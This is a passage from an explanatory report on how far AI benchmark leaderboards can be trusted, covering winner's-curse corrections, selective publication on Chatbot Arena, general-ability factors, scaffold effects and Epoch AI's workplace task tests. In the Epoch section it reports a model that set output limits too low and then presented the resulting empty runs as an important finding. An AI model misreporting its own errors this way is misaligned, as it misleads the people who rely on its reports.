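Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark has matters when the top scores are close. The leader is usually ahead partly by luck, but drawing all 500 tasks would treat its whole lead as real. The leader would then win too many of the repeat contests, and the method would underestimate the role of luck. With fewer tasks, the scores vary more, so small leads count for less and nearly equal systems change places more often, as they would on a new test. If the draws are too small, however, real differences are lost too. Xu and colleagues set *m* to *N* to the power of 0.9, a rule of thumb that did well in their simulations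 except when all the systems were equally able.

The draws also show how stable each system's rank is. If a system's 80% *rank interval* is 3 to 15, it ranked in that range in at least 80% of the draws. Xu and colleagues use these intervals to sort systems into tiers. Starting from the top of the leaderboard, they add systems to the first tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. The first system that doesn't fit starts the next tier.

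### How much the top scores shrink

In late February 2026, SWE-bench Verified listed 173 systems, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. Both used the model Claude 4.5 Opus, with different scaffolds. The correction was 1.12 points for first place and less for second. Subtracting the average of 0.9 points brings both leaders down to 78.3%. They finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system, which had scored 78.8%, finished first in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals ran from first to sixth, and 13 systems shared the top tier.

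During 2025 the record on this test rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. A small gain can still be real, and the estimate comes from the systems competing in early 2026, not those competing when each record was set. But 0.9 points is only half a standard error, so a buyer who switched systems after each of these records would often have been responding to chance.

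Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, more than one system shared the top tier. Six of the results show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
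| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two largest corrections are on tests with only 50 tasks. A short test can still produce a clear winner if one system is far enough ahead, as on Tau2 Telecom, where the leader finished first in 94.3% of the draws. A small correction doesn't guarantee a clear winner, since two systems share the top tier on WildBench even though the top score hardly changes.

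Test makers can use the same results to decide how many tasks they need. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that the expected inflation would fall to 1 point with about 630 tasks, half a point with about 2,500, and a tenth of a point with about 63,000. These figures assume the same systems and kind of tasks.

### How far to trust the correction

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, using one half to pick the winner and the other to score it again. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Luck affects scores more on half a benchmark than on a whole one, so the published top scores should be inflated by less than 2.38 points.

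Some of the shortest tests had large errors that don't show in the average. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the winner's score was 7.83 points too high before the correction and still 3.22 too high after it. On Tau2 Airline, the correction overshot, leaving the score 1.59 points too low. With only 25 tasks in each half, neither the scores nor the corrections can be very precise.

Xu and colleagues ran a second check on simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they set the true abilities. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before the correction and 0.21 after it. The typical error in any one winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction accounts for the average winner's luck, but it can't identify which winners were luckier than average.

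In the same simulation, a formula related to regression to the mean, which pulls every score towards the group average, removed only 22% of the overstatement. This is probably because the 173 systems range from very weak to very strong, so their scores are highly reliable as a group and the formula barely moves them. The leaders are much closer together, so luck affects their order far more than that of the whole field.

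The method's proofs assume the tasks are independent draws from one population and that systems in the same tier are exactly equal, with clear gaps between tiers. Neither assumption quite holds for SWE-bench Verified. Its problems come from only 12 software projects, and a system that handles one project's code well may do well on all its problems. When Xu and colleagues let results within each project rise and fall together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. When they instead widened the rank intervals from 80% to 99%, the top tier grew to 29 systems.

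The number 13 therefore depends heavily on the method's settings. The correction varies less, but it also depends on how many tasks each draw contains. Much smaller draws would raise it from 1.12 to about 1.9 points, so the published figure is at the low end of the plausible estimates. None of these versions puts either leader clearly ahead of the third-placed system, which is the more useful finding for a buyer with a shortlist.

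### When developers choose which results to publish

All of this assumes that the leaderboard includes every version tested. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and submits only the best, no calculation based on the published scores can account for the other 19.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard based on people's preferences. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, with more credit for beating stronger opponents. Developers could test unreleased models there under false names and see the results privately. Meta had 27 such variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Singh and several co-authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the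 leaderboard.

To test how much luck alone could change a rating, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In either case, a developer who could choose to publish only the higher rating would gain several places.

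LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges around 1052 and 1069 overlap, so the difference between the two copies could be due to chance. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two such scores still gets an inflated rating. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

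Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, which determined the size of the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

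The experiment with identical copies allows a rough independent estimate. Those ratings were uncertain by about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. The top-rated of 27 identical models would then be rated about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high. That is closer to LMArena's figure than to 100, and more votes would lower it. It is still more than the 17-point gap between the two copies, which had four models ranked between them.

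Testing many variants can also help a developer find one that is really better at pleasing the site's visitors. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. New votes won't remove this advantage, because it isn't luck. How much it helps a buyer depends on how closely the buyer's needs match the visitors' tastes. A water company might prefer an advisor that admits the leak records are too poor to support a recommendation, while a casual visitor might vote for the more confident answer.

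Developers can also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests. In their experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Even so, the experiment shows how training could raise a model's score on one kind of test without making it much more useful elsewhere.

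The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the rating of any model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. These new votes work much like the second half of the tasks in Xu and colleagues' split-sample check, since they played no part in selecting the variant. If the rating still includes the earlier votes, the effect of luck in those votes will fade only gradually. A developer that offers early access on the site must confirm in writing that the model tested is the one it will release. The site also keeps a public list of models it has retired.

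Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' two strictest recommendations, which were to publish the results of every variant and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Developers may still test several variants in private, subject to the site's capacity. A buyer who sees a new model at the top therefore cannot know how many other variants its developer tried, and would be wise to wait until the rating is no longer preliminary.

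New votes and larger tests can remove most of the luck from a record, but only for the kind of work the test covers. Even with 63,000 tasks, SWE-bench Verified would contain only software problems, and the water company would still have to find out whether systems that are good at fixing software also tend to be good at choosing which pipes to replace.

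## Whether rankings carry over from one kind of task to another

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that the reason was a single underlying ability, or *general factor*. If AI models have a general factor too, the water company can learn something about how well a model will handle pipe replacement from its scores in very different domains, such as programming.

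### The case for a general factor

Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, so rankings carried over nearly as well between categories as within them. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, which makes their individual correlations very rough, but the overall median covers more than a hundred pairs.

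Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyses AI models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. On five benchmarks that 19 models had all taken, a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. But the correlation between HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04.

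Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from one public leaderboard and concluded that the usual way of reporting results understates how strongly the benchmarks are related.

### Reducing a table of scores to one number

Krakauer's 90% comes from principal component analysis. The method first puts every benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then looks for the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it serves as its general score. If all the benchmarks are equally correlated, the component's share of the total variation is

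share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

where K is the number of benchmarks and r is the correlation between any two. Five benchmarks correlated at 0.73 give (1 + 4 × 0.73) / 5, or 78%. If they were unrelated, the share would be 20%, the contribution of one benchmark out of five.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has to deal with a further problem, which is that most models have taken only some of the tests. A plain average would reward a model for having taken the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution borrowed from educational testing. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses all of these numbers together so that they fit the known scores as well as possible:

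expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula also helps to interpret a lead on the index. GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, the formula gives them expected scores of 84% and 82%. On a harder test with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, halfway between the two models, their expected scores would be 52% and 48%. A two-point lead on the index is therefore small, even at the difficulty where it makes the most difference.

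All these curves rise with capability, so the index predicts the same order of models on every benchmark. A single number can't represent cases where one model beats another at mathematics but loses to it at programming.

Researchers disagree about how common such exceptions are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses newer and more varied benchmarks than Krakauer did, and finds that the first component accounts for only about half of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in which models were available and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent all cognitive tasks.

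The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, fitted four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. Together they predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single index did. Some of the improvement probably comes from including human test takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and science exams hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions the method gave different sets of abilities on different runs. The evidence for these four abilities in particular is therefore weaker than the evidence that a single index leaves something out.

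### Why the correlation is lower among close rivals

A general factor can also appear because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, which covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A correlation across such a wide range of models will be high, but people choosing an AI advisor don't choose between models released six years apart.

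Statisticians call the effect of a narrower field *range restriction*. To see how it works, put the scores on the old test and on the new task on scales with a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, the old score explains r² of the variance on the new task and other things explain the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only a shortlist of models whose old scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of u instead of 1. The variance that the old score explains shrinks to r²u², but the rest stays as large as before. The correlation within the shortlist is then

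r' = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.73 and the shortlist has 30% of the original spread, r' = 0.219 / 0.718, or about 0.31. The table gives other cases, along with the share of pairs that would keep their order if the scores followed a bell curve.

| Spread of the shortlist, compared with the whole field | Correlation | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 66% |
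| 30% | 0.31 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 53% |

These figures are illustrative, because the formula is for ordinary correlation, Epoch's 0.73 is a rank correlation, and the 30% is an assumption. The formula also applies only if the old score predicts the new one equally well for strong and weak models. Starting from 0.68, Epoch's figure for different categories, would give 0.27.

The choice between shortlisted candidates still matters, even though they performed similarly on the old test. With a correlation of 0.73 and a shortlist that has 30% of the original spread, the standard deviation of the shortlist's scores on the new task is still 72% of the whole field's. Some of that variation is luck in the new scores, but some is real difference in ability that past scores barely predict. The water company's three advisors might have almost identical records and still give advice of very different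 quality.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), a test of software for libraries, ranked models by how well they identified a document's subject and by how well they identified its genre. The first nine models to finish were all small and cheap, and the correlation between their two rankings was 0.45. When all 24 had finished, it was 0.815. With only nine models, chance could account for much of the difference, but it is in the direction expected from range restriction.

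Krakauer's results by period are less useful here. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 among four released from September 2024 on. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that models are becoming more specialized. Four models are too few to establish that, and the newest ones were also close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

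### Two leading models, divided by subject

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have similar scores, and which one ranks higher depends on the subject. Astra led on Epoch's overall index but not in software engineering. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics, the highest score any model had reached. That was six points above its software score, a bigger gap than the one between the two models on either the overall or the software index.

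Astra's successor showed the same weakness in another test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The domains averaged only 19 tasks each, so this result would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Epoch's.

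Rankings can differ even between parts of a single job. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, compared them on long office assignments. GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol still led every model on presentation. A buyer who wants a polished report for the board might reasonably prefer the older model.

Epoch AI had seen signs of a similar division a year before. After removing the general component from its benchmark scores, it found a second component, on which models scored high if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was barely large enough to distinguish from noise, but the later subject scores make it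 more believable because they divide the two companies' models in much the same way.

Epoch uses this second component to ask why the general factor exists, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but models still tend to be good at many things because customers want many things and the leading developers have the resources to work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

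If the deep view is right, the model with the highest general score is probably the best choice for a company with an unusual problem, such as replacing water pipes. If the contingent view is right, a high general score mainly reflects how much work the developer put into popular subjects. The score would then be a poor guide for pipe replacement, since it is unlikely that any developer has put much work into it.

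### Unequal preparation

One way to investigate whether rankings carry over is to give every model the same preparation before the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested the models as they were, then trained a separate copy of each model on practice questions from each benchmark and tested all 1,464 copies.

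Without the extra training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so 76% of pairs of models kept their order. Zhang and colleagues call this strong disagreement. But for scores that follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, which is close to the 0.73 that Epoch calls a high degree of agreement.

With the extra training, tau rose to 0.76, meaning that 88% of model pairs kept their order from one benchmark to another. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had been one of the biggest outliers, had an average tau with the other benchmarks of only 0.23 before the training and 0.74 after it. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%.

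The most likely explanation is that training prepares some models for a given test better than others. One developer's training data may include thousands of questions in the style of a particular benchmark, while another's includes hardly any. The first model can then score higher even if the second would learn the task better from the same data. A model trained on a lot of contract law may really be better at contract law, so this kind of preparation isn't necessarily cheating. But the advantage is specific to the subject, and a buyer who mistakes it for general ability will expect too much of the model on other subjects.

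The extra training on the benchmarks seems to have revealed a ranking that already existed, rather than creating a new one or merely making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each model predicted ordinary text published in 2025, after all the models had come out. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, this ranking, taken before the extra training, agreed with the rankings after it at an average tau of 0.78. The difference between models also followed the amount of computing power used in their original training.

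These results give some support to both of Epoch's worlds. A single dimension dominates what models can learn to do, which fits the deep view, but what they can do without further training also depends on what their developers chose to train them on. A company with records of thousands of past pipe decisions and their outcomes could train a model on them, and would then care most about the model's potential. A company that plans to use an advisor without further training is closer to the first condition, where tau was 0.52.

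Even the higher figure probably overstates the agreement a buyer would find today. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a two-hundredfold difference, and agreement would be lower among close rivals because they differ less in ability. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and only two required the model to write out an answer. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which training had gone wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The same pattern may not hold for the largest systems doing long pieces of practical work.

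Equal preparation may also explain why image-recognition models kept their order on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt version of ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a traditional benchmark as having its own training set as well as a test set, so competing models learn from the same examples. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salaudeen and Hardt in which ImageNet rankings held even after major changes to the dataset.

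The stability of ImageNet rankings is weak evidence about language models, because language models have no common training set. Their developers choose their own data and often keep it secret. The ImageNet tests also all involved the same kind of task, recognizing what was in a picture, so they are limited evidence about whether rankings carry over to a different kind.

### Strong and weak transfer

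Two recent studies of language models found little agreement between benchmarks and other tasks. In *The Fault in Our LLM Leaderboards*, Jandaghi and Ahrabian (2025) compared rankings on common leaderboards with rankings on various target tasks. The correlations were moderate at best and often below 0.5.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four popular benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and on eight other tasks that also depend on common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or an indirect request. The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

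Scores on only two of the eight tasks correlated strongly and consistently with benchmark scores. In one, the model predicts what a character will believe after missing an event, and in the other, it judges whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. On a third task, working out what a speaker implies without saying it, some correlations were negative, meaning that models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks were not much better than a random order at predicting how models ranked on the tasks.

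The benchmarks were also not much help in finding the best models. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, using a measure that equals 0.2 when the lists share one model and 0.5 when they share two. The average never exceeded 0.25.

Choosing the benchmark with the most relevant name didn't help. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks of the same kind, such as tests of social common sense with social tasks or physical common sense with physical tasks, than with tasks of the other kind. Cleaning up the benchmarks didn't help either. WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, correlated at 0.88 with the task about mistaken beliefs, while a reworded version meant to fix its flaws correlated at only 0.35.

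Part of the weakness comes from small tests. One of the eight tasks had just 31 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 9 points, so a ranking based on such scores depends a lot on luck. But the tasks on implied meaning and physical events were similar in size, with about 121 and 100 questions, so noise can't be the main reason that the physical events task was so much easier to predict.

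Bommarito found much stronger agreement between rankings on AI-written documents and rankings on documents written by people. SHELF tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can sort or search by meaning. Twenty-five AI models wrote its 62,899 documents, each on an assigned subject. Bommarito compared the SHELF rankings with rankings on passages from old books and on records from university library catalogues. The rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across four tasks: naming a document's subject, finding documents on the same subject, sorting documents into groups, and judging whether two documents share a subject.

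The scores themselves did not carry over. On a scale from 0 to 1, 21 of the models averaged 0.80 at naming the subjects of SHELF's own documents, 0.43 on the book passages and 0.52 on the catalogue records. A library could use SHELF to choose among these models, but they would be much less accurate on its own collection than on SHELF.

Several differences might explain why rankings transferred so well here and so poorly in the commonsense study. Bommarito's models varied a lot in quality, which raises correlations. That can't fully explain the difference, because every correlation stayed at 0.655 or higher after the three weakest models were removed, and the commonsense study also covered a wide range of models. Bommarito's models were also prepared more equally, since for the subject-naming test he trained a simple classifier on top of each one with examples from the same collection. That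 can't fully explain the difference either, because the other three kinds of work involved no such training and their rankings transferred just as well. Finally, Bommarito had thousands of test documents, while Gevers and Daelemans had a few dozen or a few hundred questions per task, so chance affected his rankings less.

The best explanation for the different results seems to be how much the task itself changed. Bommarito's models did the same task on new documents. In the commonsense study the task changed too, for instance from choosing a plausible story ending to detecting what someone meant by a remark. The commonsense benchmarks did predict results on two tasks, and Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that these are the most similar to the benchmarks in what they ask a model to do. ImageNet fits the same pattern, since the models did the same task on new pictures.

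Rankings sometimes carry over even between different tasks. Bommarito's 24 models finished in a similar order at identifying a document's genre and identifying its subject, although genre was much harder, with 133 options instead of 21. But a specialized field can apparently change a ranking even when the type of work stays broadly the same. Bommarito cites FinMTEB, a benchmark of financial texts, on which an embedding model's general rank did not reliably predict its rank in finance.

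Choosing which pipes to replace involves different subject matter and methods from programming or legal work. The water company would learn more from a test in which models had to prioritize repairs to bridges or power lines, using incomplete records and a fixed budget, than from a quiz about pipes. The test's resemblance to the company's task might still be superficial, as it was between the commonsense benchmarks and the tasks that shared their labels. The company could check by finding a few models that had both taken such a test and done real maintenance planning, then comparing their rankings on the two.

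## Whether benchmark leaders also lead in real use

Even if the water company found a benchmark in which models prioritize repairs much as its engineers do, the benchmark's makers would have chosen the scaffold, written the requests and graded the answers. In use, the company would run the model in its own software, its staff would write the requests, and it would judge the answers by its own standards. Any of these differences could change which system performs best.

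### The same model in a different scaffold

A scaffold can make a large difference to how well a model performs. Patel and colleagues review 14 studies by teams that each altered one part of an AI system for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. One team compared giving a model the results of a single search of reference material with letting the model search several times and follow up on what it found. Llama-4-Maverick scored 50% to 68% with the single search and about 90% with repeated searching. Granite-3-8B, a weaker model, scored 60% with repeated searching, which is within the stronger model's range with a single search.

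The team used only ten scenarios, so these figures are rough. Llama-4-Maverick took about two minutes to produce the better answers, instead of 9 to 20 seconds, and processed 4.5 to 10 times as much text. An engineer planning next year's pipe replacements can wait two minutes, but one dealing with a burst main might prefer the faster system.

Another study compared a planning model with and without time to reason before answering, using 40 scenarios. Reasoning raised the model's clarity score from 61% to 92% and reduced made-up content from 12% to 5%, but did not make it better at retrieving the right data. The two versions had similar overall averages, so a buyer who saw only those would miss a difference that matters a great deal when pipe records are incomplete.

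### Ranking models and ranking systems

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how scaffolds affect results on nine benchmarks for AI agents, covering web browsing, scientific programming, customer service and other work. Their data came from a public leaderboard and included nearly 30,000 task attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They counted a model set to two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

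They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores by its source. Which sources count as error depends on what one wants to rank. For a ranking of models,

reliability = M / (M + MT / t + MS / s + E / (t × s))

where

- M is the variance of lasting differences between models, the kind that persist across tasks and scaffolds;
- MT is the variance that arises because some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks;
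- MS is the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds;
- E is everything else, including luck on a single attempt;
- t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds.

The variances are of the log-odds of solving a task (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than of percentage scores. The formula leaves out differences between scaffolds that affect every model equally, because they don't change the models' order.

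A buyer of a complete system wants a different ranking. If a model does well because it suits its scaffold, and the buyer will use the two together, the advantage is real. The formula for systems therefore moves MS to the top:

reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E) / t)

Here S is the variance of lasting differences between scaffolds, and ST is the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit particular tasks.

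The two results can be far apart. In an invented example, if E is 3.3, every other variance is 1, and the benchmark has 100 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.98 for ranking systems but only 0.66 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would raise the second figure to just 0.67, because MS / s stays at 0.5 however many tasks there are. Using four scaffolds with the same 100 tasks would raise it to 0.79.

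The real benchmarks follow this pattern. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for system rankings and from 0.148 to 0.841 for model rankings. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already has 300 tasks, the estimated increase is from 0.148 to 0.153.

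The same analysis estimates how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. These estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in only one. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so its estimates depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

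Across all nine benchmarks, the data don't show whether lasting differences are larger between models or between scaffolds. But there is an 84% probability that the scaffold has more influence than the model on which tasks a system solves. Two scaffolds can therefore produce the same average while failing different tasks. If the water company changes its advisor's scaffold and the overall score stays the same, the new version might still be worse at the few tasks the company cares about most.

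The high figures for systems apply only if a buyer uses the same model and scaffold that the leaderboard tested. They measure how well a ranking would hold up on more tasks of the same kind. They also cover strong and weak systems together, so close rivals are harder to separate. The lower figures are more relevant to a company that plans to put a model into its own software.

### Pooling different benchmarks

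Some models also suit particular benchmarks, and adding tasks to one benchmark does not average out that advantage. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a single typical benchmark ranks models with a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks would raise it to about 0.75. Reliability rises because averaging across nine benchmarks divides the variance due to a model's fit with particular benchmarks by nine.

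Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost roughly $8,100 and still give a projected reliability of 0.71.

These figures are projections from a statistical model, but Hardy and colleagues also checked their pooled ranking against four benchmarks they had left out. Its average Kendall's tau with them was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. By the usual conversion, about 89% of pairs kept their order under the pooled ranking, compared with 73% under the simple average. Part of the improvement may come from accounting for which scaffolds each model used and which tests it took, which a simple average ignores.

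The check was small, with only six or seven models in common on three of the four benchmarks. It was also fairly easy, because two of the four closely resemble benchmarks in the original nine. One is the full SWE-bench Verified, and the nine include a shortened version. The results are better evidence that a ranking holds on similar agent tests than that it holds in a new domain.

Even with all the data pooled, many models ranked next to each other had close to a 50% chance of being in the wrong order. Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings.

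### A contest with a hidden evaluation

The industrial maintenance contest involved a smaller change than moving from a test to real use, because its hidden evaluation was also a test. If the scores in the planning track followed a bell curve, the rank correlation of 0.69 would mean that about 75% of pairs of teams kept their order in the hidden evaluation. Patel and colleagues also report that the 20 teams had only eight different public scores between them, which left many of them tied on the public leaderboard.

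The execution track had a correlation of −0.13, but 13 teams are too few for this result to add much. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 0.2 either way would have required nearly 100 teams.

Patel and colleagues propose treating a correlation below 0.85 under at least two of three kinds of shift as one sign that leaderboards don't predict well enough. That is a demanding standard. At a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of pairs of systems would keep their order, and such a ranking would still be useful to a buyer with no other information.

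### Epoch's tests on its own work

The tests that Epoch AI ran on its own work are closer to what the water company needs, because Epoch both set the tasks and judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

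Epoch scored the work on each task against a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the failures would be hard for a busy manager to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement.

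Epoch's general index did not predict how the leading models would rank on Epoch's tasks. In October GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index, and it also leads in the slightly lower scores Lee gives, but the two models tied on the tasks. In November their successors roughly tied on the index, but Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but not as well as an employee.

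The index was still useful for broader distinctions. The two models that led it in November were well ahead of most others on general ability. In October, models with openly published weights, which tend to rank lower, struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks.

The strength of the evidence from a 17-point gap depends largely on how consistent the gap was from task to task. With 11 tasks, the number in October, a 17-point lead reaches two standard errors only if the gap's standard deviation across tasks is 28 points or less. A model might easily be 40 points ahead on one task and 10 behind on the next, so luck could account for a good part of such a lead. Tasks from the same area may also favour the same model, which leaves fewer independent comparisons than tasks. The November result is good evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at Epoch's work, but it is a weak guide to how much better.

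The two rounds are also hard to compare exactly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to track what AI still can't do, but it also removes a success from Fable's record. If Fable had scored 100% on that task and GPT-6 Astra 60%, including it with the other 11 would have given Fable a lead of about three points in October instead of a tie.

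Checking each piece of work by hand limits how many tasks an organization can use, and an AI judge would be cheaper. Patel and colleagues cite a test on 30 maintenance scenarios in which an AI judge's agreement with other raters was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts' agreement with one another on the same scenarios ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Luck would affect the scores less in a larger test with an AI judge, but any bias in the judge would remain.

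### A different order on other expert work

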